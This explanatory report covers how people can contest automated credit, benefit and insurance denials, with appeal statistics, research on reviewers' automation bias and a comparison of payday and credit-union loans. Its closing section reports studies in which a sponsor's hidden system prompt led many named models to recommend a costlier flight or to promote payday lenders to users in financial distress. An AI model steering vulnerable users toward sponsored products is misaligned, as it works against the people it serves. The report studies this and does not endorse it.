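The employee should receive the conversation and the decision record, so the person doesn't have to start again. If nobody is available, the assistant should give a realistic time for a callback and record any appeal request with that day's date. The assistant should also tell the person whether the employee can change the decision or only explain it.

Some emergencies require practical help. If a woman writes that her insurer has refused her insulin and she has none left, the assistant should tell her to contact her doctor or pharmacist right away, or emergency services if she is ill, and help her mark her appeal as urgent. A hotline for emotional support won't solve her problem. Shi and colleagues saw a small model sometimes make the mistake of answering emotional medical questions only by referring people to crisis support.

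If someone hints at suicide, the assistant should stop discussing the case and ask directly. "This is going to kill me" might be a figure of speech, a fear about losing treatment or a statement of intent, and guessing wrong could be dangerous. In the US, people can call or text 988 at any hour to reach a trained crisis counselor. A reply might be:

> Are you thinking about killing yourself? You can call or text 988 right now to talk to a trained counselor. If you might act on it soon, call 911. I'm also connecting you with one of our staff, and you can keep writing to me while you wait.
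>
> I've recorded your request for a hearing as of today, so you don't need to do anything about it tonight.

The assistant should include the last paragraph only if it has recorded the request. It shouldn't promise to reverse the decision, even to comfort the person, because it can't keep that promise.

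## Correcting errors, human review and appeals

When a benefits agency relies on a wrong fact, the recipient can demand a hearing before an official who can restore the lost benefits. A loan applicant turned down because of an error in her credit report can make the credit bureau correct it, but she then has to persuade the lender to reconsider her application.

### What each route can achieve

An applicant who finds an error in a credit report can dispute it with the bureau for free. The bureau must investigate and contact the company that supplied the information. If nobody can verify an item, the bureau must correct or delete it. The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 report to Congress on credit report accuracy describes a study in which 1,001 people checked their reports with expert help. About 26% disputed something that could affect their credit score, 21% got at least one report changed,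 and 5% moved into a better risk category as a result. The figures are old, but the study covered ordinary consumers, not only people who had complained.

Correcting a credit report doesn't reverse a denial. The applicant has to send the corrected report to the lender and ask for a new decision, which federal credit law doesn't require the lender to make. If the mistake is in the lender's own records, such as a misread pay stub, the credit bureau can't fix it and the applicant should contact the lender directly.

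A benefits hearing can change the decision itself. If the person wins, the agency generally has to restore the benefits it wrongly withheld. Someone with Medicaid coverage through a private plan usually has to appeal to the plan before asking the state for a hearing.

Health insurance appeals also have two stages. The plan first reconsiders its decision in an internal appeal. The case can then go to external review, where an independent medical reviewer decides and the insurer has to comply. External review mainly covers disputes that involve medical judgment, so it rarely helps someone whose policy plainly excludes a treatment. A Medicare Advantage plan that upholds its denial of care must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask.

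| Route | Time to ask | Usual time for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute with a credit bureau | No deadline | 30 days, sometimes 45 |
| Reconsideration by a lender | No federal deadline | No federal deadline |
| SNAP hearing | 90 days | 60 days |
| Medicaid hearing | Up to 90 days, depending on the state | 90 days |
| Appeal to a private Medicaid plan | 60 days | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
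| Appeal to an employer or marketplace health plan | 180 days | 30 days before treatment, 60 days after it, or 72 hours if urgent |
| External review of a health plan's decision | Four months after the plan's final denial | 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Appeal to a Medicare Advantage plan | 65 days from the date of the notice | 30 days before treatment, 60 days for payment, or 72 hours if urgent |
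| Fast appeal when Medicare Advantage is ending nursing-facility care | Noon on the day before coverage ends | The day after the reviewer has the records |

A person who wants to keep a benefit during an appeal often has to act within about 10 days, long before the deadline in the table. The fast appeal for nursing care allows the least time, and a family that gets the minimum two days' notice may have only one day to decide.

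### How many people appeal and how many win

KFF, a health policy research nonprofit, analyzes data that insurers on the federal marketplace report to the government. According to its *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), these insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims, and customers appealed at least 262,982 of them, or 0.3%. KFF calculates that insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials, although its published counts give 63%. At least 5,881 cases went on to external review, about 7 for every 100,000 denials.

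People are less passive than the figure of 0.3% suggests. About a quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. A duplicate claim doesn't need an appeal, and a clinic can often fix a missing code by filing again. But many people also don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of marketplace customers knew they could take a denial to a government agency or independent expert.

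Appeals are more common and far more successful when a Medicare Advantage plan refuses to approve care in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of 4.1 million denials, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. The reversal rate ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene.

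For Medicaid, the best comparison is *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans and Limited State Oversight Raise Concerns* (2023), a report by the federal health department's inspector general on private Medicaid plans in 2019.

| Program | Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals at least partly successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace plans, claims after treatment, 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% |
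| Medicare Advantage, requests before treatment, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, requests before treatment, 2022 | 72,000 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Private Medicaid plans, requests before treatment, 2019 | 2.2 million | 11% | 36% |

Those Medicaid appeals went to the plans. The best-known figures for hearings before an official come from Social Security disability benefits, where judges have approved roughly half the claims they heard in recent years. Most of those applicants had already lost twice, at the initial decision and on reconsideration, so the judges saw only the people who kept appealing.

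### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials that people appealed, but so few people appealed that these reversals made up only about 9% of all denials. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every other denial was right, the error rate would be 9%. If all the denials that nobody appealed were wrong too, it would be 98%. The reversal rate doesn't show where in that range the true error rate lies.

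People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, as are people whose doctors will help with the paperwork. That would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or never understand the letter.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake, either. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents. If the plan in the MRI example approves the scan after the therapist sends the missing records, the successful appeal doesn't show that the reviewer misread anything, though the patient has still had to wait.

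Measuring errors requires rechecking a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. For a 2022 report on Medicare Advantage, the inspector general's reviewers examined a sample of denials from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. States must also recheck a sample of the cases in which they refused or ended SNAP benefits. Rechecking can reveal a far worse problem than appeals suggest, as it did with Michigan's automated fraud findings.

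### Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

A right to human review is worth little if the reviewer accepts whatever the software recommends. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this tendency by asking 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Reading a scan differs from reviewing a loan file, but the results show that wrong suggestions can mislead even trained specialists who are looking directly at the evidence.

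In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, as Niklas (2019) reported in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system*. Clerks lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors, so the low rate may not mean that the software was nearly always right.

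Reviewers don't always defer to software. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made the software show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up other records, which probably explains much of the difference between them and reviewers who see only a score.

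The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence may also matter. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before relying on an AI's advice, such as having them answer before seeing its recommendation. These methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than showing an explanation did, though people liked them less. An institution could apply this by giving its reviewer the person's objection and documents first, and the model's score last.

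Human review can't work if reviewers spend only seconds on each case. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, which isn't enough time to open a medical record. An institution can check whether its reviewers have enough time by mixing files with known mistakes into their work and counting how many they catch. This is a better test than the share of decisions they change, because a careful reviewer of a good model will rarely need to change anything.

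### What Colorado's drafts asked of reviewers

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules on automated decisions were unusually detailed about the reviewer. They said the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't report to the person who did. ERISA already requires that separation in appeals to employer health plans. The draft also protected reviewers from retaliation and required the business to keep timestamps, the available evidence and a written justification. The reviewer's reasons had to address the person's evidence and not just repeat how the software works.

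Under the draft, a review could still involve very little. In one of its examples, a shopper applies for a store's credit card at the checkout and the software rejects her. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the cutoff, and the review ends there. This would catch a malfunction, but not a low score caused by a stranger's debt in her credit file. The draft required a fuller review for housing. When a tenant showed that an investigation had cleared him of lease violations, the reviewer had to consider that evidence because the software had never received it.

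The department later revised this draft. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified in October that many of the draft rules would let businesses "continue to avoid responsibility", according to EPIC. The adopted text does make it harder to present a quick glance as independent judgment. In one of its examples, described by Staney, a manager hires the top name on a software-ranked list without looking at anything else, and then has no evidence that the software didn't influence the choice.

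In her comment on the October draft, published by Contestability, Kerry Thornhill argues that people need specific grounds to contest a decision. She gives the example of a job applicant who is told that the employer considered "employment information", which gives him nothing to investigate. If the employer says it recorded four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, he can show that the record is wrong, argue that the employer misapplied its criterion, or question what it inferred from his work history.

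Thornhill also asks businesses to separate the factors behind the software's output from their own reasons for acting on it. A lender might fully explain why a model gave someone a low score without explaining why the lender refuses people with that score. An applicant who accepts every fact in the file could object only to the lender's reason for refusing.

In her comment, she also asks for protection from avoidable harm during a review, and the August draft would have required businesses to suspend the decision where possible. There is nothing to suspend when a loan is refused, but pausing a bank account closure or the transfer of a debt to collections could matter more than the review itself, since a correction 45 days later may not undo the damage.

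### What an assistant can do well

An assistant's most useful task is to find the deadline for requesting a hearing and make sure the request is sent in time. The request doesn't need an argument. The man whose home care is due to drop on December 18 can send two sentences today, saying that he wants a hearing and wants to keep his 40 hours until the decision, and collect evidence afterwards. If the assistant spends a week perfecting his case first, he could lose care. The assistant should also tell him whether he might have to repay anything if he loses.

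Next, it can match each stated reason to something that would rebut it.

| Stated reason | What could rebut it |
|---|---|
| Income too low for the payment | Recent pay stubs that show overtime, or a letter from the employer |
| An unpaid debt that belongs to someone else | The credit report, and a dispute with the bureau |
| You can dress without help | The nurse's assessment, a statement from the home aide, and a doctor's letter |
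| Only two weeks of physical therapy | The therapist's records for the other four weeks |
| You did not return a form | A fax receipt, a postal receipt or a screenshot of the upload |

If the person has no such document, the assistant should say so plainly. The person may be able to get it, but the denial may also be correct.

A draft should then be short enough for a busy reviewer to check in a minute. For the woman who needs the MRI, it could read:

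> I am appealing your refusal to approve an MRI of my lower back. You said my records show two weeks of physical therapy. I completed six weeks, from January 19 to February 27, without improvement. The therapist's records are enclosed. Please also send me a free copy of my claim file and the guideline you used.

She should check every date before signing, because the assistant can't know what happened to her beyond what she has told it.

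Some cases need a lawyer, who can question the agency's witness or notice that the agency has misread the law. Legal aid groups represent many people with low incomes at benefits hearings. When a housing, food or medical benefit is at stake, an assistant should suggest legal aid early rather than after the appeal has failed. The assistant can also prepare a one-page timeline and a list of documents, so the lawyer spends less of the first meeting sorting papers.

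### AI tools that write insurance appeals

Several services now use AI to write insurance appeals. Claimable, a company that sells them, has reported a success rate above 80%. That is well above the marketplace figure of 34%, but about the same as Medicare Advantage patients already achieve. Customers who pay for an appeal may also have better cases than people who don't. To show that the tool helps, researchers would have to give it to some patients at random and compare their results with those of similar patients who appealed without it.

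A tool can also damage a good case by inventing evidence. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write literature reviews on three psychiatric conditions. About 20% of its 176 citations were invented, and 45% of the real ones contained errors. The invented share was 6% for depression and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less.

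This pattern is a problem for patients like Rich Kaplan, whose successful appeal relied on a ChatGPT-assisted review of research on a rare disease. Newer models that search the literature probably invent far fewer sources, but they can still cite a real article that doesn't support the claim, which is harder to spot than a fake title. A patient should therefore open every source, find the passage that supports the appeal and ask the doctor to confirm that it applies. An invented symptom is worse than an invented article because the patient then submits a false statement about their own health to the insurer.

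Easy drafting also affects the people who read the complaints and disputes. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that complaints to the CFPB rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. The agency blamed credit-repair firms and social media influencers, so the rise isn't evidence about AI, but it does show how quickly complaints to a free channel can increase when someone makes them easy to submit in bulk. Credit bureaus may dismiss disputes that they reasonably judge frivolous, and a mass-produced letter can make a dispute about a genuine error look frivolous.

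Insurers could face the same problem. If marketplace customers appealed 3% of denials instead of 0.3%, insurers would have about 2.6 million appeals to read instead of 263,000. With the same staff, a reviewer who now has an hour for each appeal would have six minutes, and insurers would be tempted to use software to answer appeals written by patients' software. Some of the additional appeals would be justified, so insurers shouldn't discourage them. Insurers could avoid many of them by naming the missing document in the denial. Patients' tools could help by sending that document with a one-paragraph letter instead of ten pages of argument.

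## Legitimate options after a denial

An appeal can take weeks or fail, and meanwhile the person needs the money, the credit record or the coverage. A refusal from one lender doesn't mean every lender will refuse. Terry Fischl, for example, got a cheaper loan from a local bank after GMAC turned him down. People with weaker finances have fewer choices, and the easiest loan to get is often among the most expensive.

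### What makes an option legitimate

An assistant should recommend an option only if:

- it meets the need behind the application
- the person can see its full cost, including fees, before agreeing to it
- the person probably qualifies
- the provider has the license or charter it needs
- borrowing nothing is also among the choices.

An applicant may be able to meet the underlying need without the product they were denied. For example, a woman who was refused a car loan because her income was too low for the payments still has to get to work, and a cheaper car or a shared ride might be enough. Another lender might approve the same loan at twice the interest rate, but she would be even less able to afford the payments.

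People can check a company's license with their state's financial or insurance regulator. A license is only a minimum, though, because many states license lenders that charge annual rates of several hundred percent.

Not borrowing also has consequences, such as a late fee or a month without a car. The assistant should state them so the person can compare them with the cost of a loan. For example, a $35 late fee is cheaper than paying $60 to borrow the money for two weeks.

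### When the person needs cash

Whoever sent the bill is often the best place to start. Hospitals, utilities, landlords and tax offices may let people pay over several months, sometimes without interest. It is best to ask before the bill goes to a debt collector, and to get the terms in writing. Nonprofit hospitals in the US must have a written policy on financial assistance, which can reduce or cancel a bill.

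Some employers, charities and local governments run hardship funds that give people money they don't have to repay. These funds often pay only for certain things, such as rent or heating, and can run out before the end of the year.

A nonprofit credit counselor can go through a person's budget, and the first session is usually free. If the problem is card debt, the counselor may set up a debt management plan, in which card companies lower their interest rates and the person makes one monthly payment for three to five years. The plan doesn't provide new cash, and many people drop out before the end.

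If the person still has to borrow, a credit union may offer a payday alternative loan. An ordinary payday loan is small and usually due in full on the borrower's next payday. *Payday Alternative Loans* (2019), a rule from the National Credit Union Administration, which regulates federal credit unions, instead requires roughly equal installments so that borrowers never face one large payment. Credit unions can't charge for extending the loan, which removes their incentive to keep people in debt. America's Credit Unions' *Comparing PALs I and PALs II Loans* describes two versions of the loan.

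| | PALs I | PALs II |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $200 to $1,000 | Up to $2,000 |
| Time to repay | One to six months | One to 12 months |
| Wait after joining the credit union | At least one month | None |
| Overdraft fees on loan payments | Allowed | Banned |

Both versions have a maximum interest rate of 28% and an application fee of up to $20, according to Experian's *What Is a Payday Alternative Loan (PAL)?*. The 28% is ten percentage points above the general ceiling for federal credit unions, which their regulator, the NCUA, sets for up to 18 months at a time. In February, NCUA (2026) announced that this ceiling would stay at 18% until September 10, 2027, and its chairman, Kyle Hauptman, confirmed that the 28% rate remains available. If the general ceiling returned to the statutory 15%, the limit on payday alternative loans would also fall to 15%.

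### What a $400 loan costs

Suppose a lender turns down a man who wanted $400 for an overdue electricity bill, and he considers a payday loan. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, give $15 per $100 for two weeks as a typical price, so he would pay $60. The annual percentage rate (APR), which expresses the cost of credit as a yearly rate, is:

> 15% × 365 ÷ 14 ≈ 391%

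If he can't repay the loan on payday, he may be able to renew it for another two weeks by paying the $60. Ten weeks and five renewals after taking out the loan, he has paid $300 in fees and still owes the $400.

A credit union that charges 28% a year adds 2.33% a month to whatever he still owes. If he repays the loan over six months, his monthly payment is:

> 400 × 0.02333 ÷ (1 − 1.02333⁻⁶) ≈ $72.22

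He pays about $33 in interest, and the $20 application fee brings the cost to $53.

| Way to cover the $400 | Total cost | Still owed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Interest-free payment plan with the electricity company | $0 | $0 |
| Payday alternative loan over six months | $53 | $0 |
| Payday loan repaid after two weeks | $60 | $0 |
| Payday loan renewed five times, after ten weeks | $300 so far | $400 |

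If he repays the payday loan on time, it costs only $7 more than the credit union's loan. But he has to pay $460 all at once, rather than about $72 a month to the credit union. More than 80% of US payday loans in 2011 and 2012 led to another loan within 30 days, according to CFPB figures that Allcott and colleagues cite.

The comparison also shows why an assistant should give a loan's cost in dollars as well as its rate. On such a small loan, counting the $20 fee as interest would raise the credit union's rate from 28% to about 47%.

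The main problem with payday alternative loans is that they are hard to find. In September 2025, 467 federal credit unions offered them, or about one in six, according to NCUA. At the end of 2018, a year before the more flexible version became available, 606 did. The total owed also fell slightly, from $145 million to $139 million. Credit unions made $227 million of these loans in 2022, then a record, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Credit Union Small-Dollar Loan Volume Hit New High in 2022* (2023). By comparison, Americans borrowed about $35 billion from payday lenders in 2016. Credit unions also assess applicants and can turn them down. These figures don't measure whether borrowers ended up better off.

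### Whether payday loans help people with no better choice

Some people can't get any of the cheaper options, and economists disagree about whether a payday loan helps or harms them. Payday borrowers are usually short of money already, so to measure a loan's effect, researchers have to compare them with similar people who didn't get one.

*How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, by Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, uses data on nearly every payday loan in the UK in 2012 and 2013 to compare first-time applicants who scored just above a lender's cutoff with those who scored just below it. For the first two or three months, the loans slightly reduced defaults and other signs of distress. But six to 12 months after the loan, borrowers were 31 percentage points more likely to miss a payment on another debt than they would have been without it.

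Two American studies also found harm. Skiba and Tobacman (2019), in *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?*, estimated that payday loans doubled the rate of personal bankruptcy. Melzer, in *The Real Costs of Credit Access*, compared places with easier and harder access to payday loans and found that access made it more difficult for low-income households to pay their mortgage, rent and utility bills.

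The best evidence that payday loans can help comes from emergencies. *Payday lenders* (Morse, 2011) found that foreclosures rose by 4.5 per 1,000 homes after natural disasters in California, and that the presence of payday lenders prevented 1.0 to 1.3 of them. Restricting these loans can also fail to reduce people's debts. *Consumer Borrowing after Payday Bans*, by Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff, found that borrowers shifted to other high-interest credit, though the poorest did so less. Skiba had linked payday loans to bankruptcy, but *Regulation on the Margins*, by Skiba, Blasinsky and Anders, found that limiting the size of online payday loans increased borrowers' later debts. It describes these borrowers as severely short of other credit.

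These findings can all be true. A loan that saves someone's home after a wildfire may be worth a very high fee, but someone who borrows to cover a regular bill will be short of money again on the next payday. Morse cautions that not all payday loans are for emergencies. Gathergood and colleagues found less harm among applicants with higher credit scores. The UK has since capped prices and limited renewals, so their results may overstate the harm from payday loans there today.

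Another argument is about whether payday borrowers foresee that they will borrow again. Allcott and colleagues surveyed 1,205 people taking out payday loans in Indiana in early 2019. On average, they put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70%, and the actual figure was 74%. The least experienced quarter underestimated their chance by 20 percentage points. Many borrowers also wanted help to stop. Participants valued a $100 reward for staying out of payday debt more highly than they would have if they had fully trusted their self-control.

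In the researchers' model, which is based on these results, banning payday loans makes borrowers worse off, while limiting repeat loans might make them better off. The model doesn't count every possible harm, and it describes people who had already chosen a payday lender. The survey's most useful finding for an assistant is that people who have taken out few payday loans recently are the most likely to need a warning about repeat borrowing.

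The newest evidence comes from Illinois, North Dakota and South Dakota, which capped rates at 36% for payday lenders and similar companies. In *Less for You, More for Me*, Chakrabarti, Garcia and colleagues (2025) compared people in those states with people in seven states without caps. Among the tenth of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, debts fell by about 17% and the number of credit accounts by about 20%, while somewhat safer borrowers got more credit. Delinquencies among the lowest-scoring borrowers didn't improve.

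Liberty Street Economics' *The Unintended Effects of Interest Rate Caps* (2026), a post by some of the same researchers, argues that this casts doubt on the benefits of caps for risky borrowers. That is fair, but the results also weaken the case that the lost loans were helping those borrowers. If people had relied on the loans to keep up with their bills, delinquencies should have risen without them, and there is no clear sign that they did. However, the estimates are imprecise, and credit bureau files miss many payday loans.

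Supporters of the Illinois cap describe a different result. *The PLPA Is Still Working; But the Predatory Lenders Strike Back!*, a report on the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act by the advocacy group Woodstock Institute, notes that Illinois had 518 licensed payday stores in 2011 and now has none, and calls consumer lending robust. Both accounts could be right, because lending as a whole can look healthy while the riskiest borrowers lose access. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that debts fell by only 0.9% across all borrowers in the three states.

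### When the person needs a credit record

A secured credit card suits someone with little or no credit history. The customer pays a deposit, often $200 or more, which usually becomes the card's limit, and the card company reports the payments to credit bureaus. A first credit score typically takes about six months of reports. The customer should check that the company reports to all three main bureaus and should keep the balance low, because a $100 purchase uses half of a $200 limit.

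The card ties up cash, so it is a poor choice for someone who needs money now. It would also do little for the man in the scorecard example, who already has cards and needs to pay them down. If he applied for another, he could lose points for recent inquiries.

With a credit-builder loan, the lender holds the money in an account until the customer has made all the payments. In 2020 the CFPB published a randomized study of about 1,500 credit union members who were interested in one. The loans made people with no existing loans 24% more likely to have a credit score. Scores seem to have fallen slightly for people who already had loans, probably because the extra payment made it harder to keep up with the others. An assistant should therefore ask about existing debts before suggesting a credit-builder loan.

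### When an agency refuses or cuts a benefit

Each program has its own rules, so a family that earns too much for SNAP may still qualify for reduced-price school meals or for WIC, which provides food for pregnant women and young children. Food banks usually ask for less paperwork and can help the same week. In most of the US, people can call 211 to find local help with food, rent or utilities.

Some losses are much harder to replace. The man whose home care is dropping by 12 hours a week could ask a center for independent living, a local organization run largely by disabled people, about other help. The center is unlikely to find him 12 free hours a week, and many state programs have waiting lists, so the hearing is still his best option.

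People who lose Medicaid can usually buy a plan on the health insurance marketplace without waiting for the yearly enrollment period, often with a subsidy. But under the 2025 law, people who lose Medicaid for failing to meet its work requirement can't get that subsidy. For them, proving their hours or an exemption may be the only affordable way to stay insured.

### When an insurer refuses coverage

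Most states have a last-resort plan, often called a FAIR plan, for homeowners whom ordinary insurers turn down. It usually costs more and covers less. Some FAIR policies cover fire but not theft or liability, so the owner may need a second policy. States also have arrangements that make auto insurers share high-risk drivers.

Going without insurance can be worse than paying too much for it. Nearly every state requires drivers to have car insurance, and if a homeowner's policy lapses, the mortgage lender can buy an expensive one and charge the owner. An assistant should explain these risks when it presents going without insurance as an option.

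Marketplace health plans can't refuse people or charge them more because of an illness. But the woman whose employer's plan refused an MRI generally can't switch to one mid-year just because she is unhappy with her current plan, and the new plan might refuse the scan too. While her appeal continues, she could ask an independent imaging center what the scan costs in cash.

State Health Insurance Assistance Programs give free, impartial advice to people with Medicare, and "navigators" do the same for marketplace customers. Navigators may be hard to reach because the federal government cut their funding by about 90% in 2025.

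### How an assistant should present the options

The assistant should first make sure that looking for alternatives won't make the person miss an appeal deadline. It should then leave out options that would arrive too late. A loan that requires a month of membership won't help someone whose electricity will be cut off next week. It can order the rest by total cost, starting with those that involve no new debt, and should ignore any commission the seller pays. Two or three suggestions are usually enough, since the person would have to sort through a longer list themselves.

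An independent assistant often doesn't know the person's state, income or debts. It should ask for the facts that would rule out the most options, such as the state, the date the money is due and whether the person belongs to a credit union. It doesn't need a Social Security number or bank password. If the person prefers not to answer, the assistant can state the conditions for each option and explain how to check them. For public benefits, it should look up the current rules or send the person to the agency, because Arunkumar's tests showed that language models do much worse when they rely on memory.

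The assistant should never tell a person they qualify for credit when they only might. A person who applies to five lenders on that advice may get five refusals and five inquiries on their credit report. Many lenders offer a preliminary check that doesn't affect the person's credit score, and the assistant should suggest that first.

To the man with the overdue electricity bill, it could write:

> You could call the electricity company today and ask for a payment plan. Many offer one without interest, but I don't know your company's rules. You could also ask whether it will keep your power on while you apply for help with the bill, and call 211 to find local funds. If you still need to borrow, a federal credit union might lend you $400 at a cost of about $53 over six months. Most don't offer these loans, and some make new members wait a month. I can't tell yet whether you would qualify. When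 is the bill due, which state are you in, and do you belong to a credit union?

If he has tried all of this and decides on a payday loan, the assistant shouldn't lecture him or refuse to discuss it. It should tell him that he will owe $460 on payday and that most people borrow again, and ask how much of the $400 he needs. Many states require payday lenders to offer a repayment plan without extra fees. Before he signs, he should find out how to request one, because he may have to ask before the loan is due.

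## How denied applicants are steered to costly products

When a lender turns someone down, the person usually still needs the money and has one fewer place to get it. Companies that sell expensive credit want these applicants because people with cheaper choices rarely buy it. For the same reason, sellers of costly products want families who have lost Medicaid and drivers whose insurers have dropped them. Whoever advises these people next can often earn a commission by recommending a costly product, but usually earns nothing by suggesting a payment plan or an appeal.

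An assistant that recommends a payday lender because the lender pays for the mention is steering the applicant, even if every fact it gives about the loan is true.

### How a rejected application makes money

Lead generators are companies that collect and sell the details of people who want loans. Suppose the man with the $400 electricity bill fills out a form on a loan-finding website after his bank refuses him. The site typically offers his application to one buyer after another, starting with whoever pays most, and sells it to the first that accepts. A payday lender that expects $300 in fees from a borrower who keeps renewing can pay far more for his details than a credit union that would earn $53 from him. His application therefore tends to go to the lender that would charge him most.

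Even if no lender wants an applicant, a credit-repair company might buy his details and charge him to dispute errors in his credit report, which he could do himself for free.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described this trade in a 2022 case against ITMedia Solutions. It said ITMedia and its affiliates had run hundreds of websites since at least 2012 that enticed people into entering their Social Security numbers and bank details. Sites such as badcreditloans.com promised to share this information only with lenders, but the FTC alleged that 84% of the applications collected since January 2016 had not gone to lenders, according to *FTC Lead Generation Marketing Violation Lawsuit Settles*, a summary by the law firm Klein Moynihan Turco. Mondaq's *ITMedia to pay $1.5 million penalty* reports that the buyers included marketers, debt-relief firms and credit-repair firms. Hunton Andrews Kurth's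 *FTC Settles with Loan Application Company* adds that ITMedia often didn't know what the buyers wanted the information for, and allegedly resold people's credit scores illegally.

ITMedia paid $1.5 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The 84% covers everyone who filled out the forms, so it doesn't show how many of them a lender had already refused. But a site called badcreditloans.com mainly attracts people who have been refused or expect to be. In an earlier, similar case, the FTC accused Blue Global, which ran dozens of loan sites, of selling applications to almost anyone who would pay, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Halts Operation That Unlawfully Shared and Sold Consumers’ Sensitive Data*.

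Steering can also cause a denial. Credit Karma, which shows people their credit scores and recommends cards and loans, told some users that they were "pre-approved" and had a 90% chance of approval. Almost a third of those who applied for some of these offers were denied, and many then saw their credit scores fall, according to FTC allegations reported in American Banker's *Credit Karma's $3 million fine for alleged false pre-approvals finalized*. Credit Karma's own tests had shown that "pre-approved" drew more clicks than "excellent" odds.

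Credit Karma had reason to know that the wording "pre-approved" misled people. Its training materials prepared staff for questions from "pre-approved" customers who had been denied, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC enters into consent order with Credit Karma* (2022). The FTC (2022) quoted one employee who objected that if users only had a good chance of approval, "we should call it that." The company paid $3 million and has stopped using the claim.

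### How an assistant can steer

Paid placement is the easiest form of steering to see. In ChatGPT, an ad appears in a separate block marked "Sponsored". OpenAI planned to match ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they had responded to, according to Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*.

A business that builds an assistant on another company's model writes a system prompt, a set of instructions for the model that customers normally can't see. A lender could use this prompt to have the assistant mention a partner's high-interest card to everyone the lender turns down. The suggestion would look like advice because customers wouldn't see the instruction behind it.

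The company behind an assistant, or behind an app inside it, can also earn a commission when someone clicks a link, applies or gets approved. Several companies that sell or compare financial products now offer services in ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *LendingTree Connects ChatGPT Conversations to Its Financial Services Marketplace* (2026) reports that LendingTree launched a plug-in for mortgage rates, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Now Helps You Pick a Credit Card* (2026) describes similar moves by Experian, Synchrony and Klarna. Credit Karma also has a ChatGPT app that recommends cards and loans.

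Credit Karma typically gets paid when a user is approved, according to American Banker's *Credit Karma embeds generative AI in overhauled app*. This gives the company a reason to avoid recommending products the user can't get, but no reason to recommend the cheaper of two products the user can get. Its AI "Debt Assistant", announced in Credit Karma's *Less Debt, More Clarity, and a Plan for Your Paycheck*, combines a debt plan with loan offers. A consolidation loan can reduce interest costs, but a nonprofit counselor might reduce them without a new loan.

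An assistant that searches the web may repeat a comparison site's ranking as its own advice, even if the site ranks lenders by what they pay it. Its answers can also be biased when nobody is known to have paid. In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? reported that ChatGPT and Perplexity, when asked how to claim a tax refund, had linked to companies that charge for the service as well as to the free government site.

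A model might also favor costly products because lenders publish far more about their loans than electricity companies do about their payment plans, and the model's training text reflects this. This is plausible but would be hard to show without comparing the model's answers with the options available to the person.

### What models do when a sponsor pays

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle a conflict between a sponsor and a user. In the main experiment, a travel site's system prompt instructed 23 models to favor certain airlines. Each model then had to recommend one of two similar flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

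Another experiment is closer to a rejected applicant's situation. Ten models had a system prompt with instructions to promote two payday lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". The user then described a money problem, such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent or unable to afford a younger brother's insulin, and asked what to do.

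*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments with two older OpenAI models and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table combines the results.

| Model | Study | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Promoted payday lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Wu and colleagues | 28% | 0% to 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Wu and colleagues | 37% | At least 60% |
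| GPT-5.1 | Wu and colleagues | 50% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Wu and colleagues | 83% | At least 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Maier and colleagues | 61% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Maier and colleagues | 45% | 100% |
| Ten open-weight models, average | Maier and colleagues | 47% | 96% |

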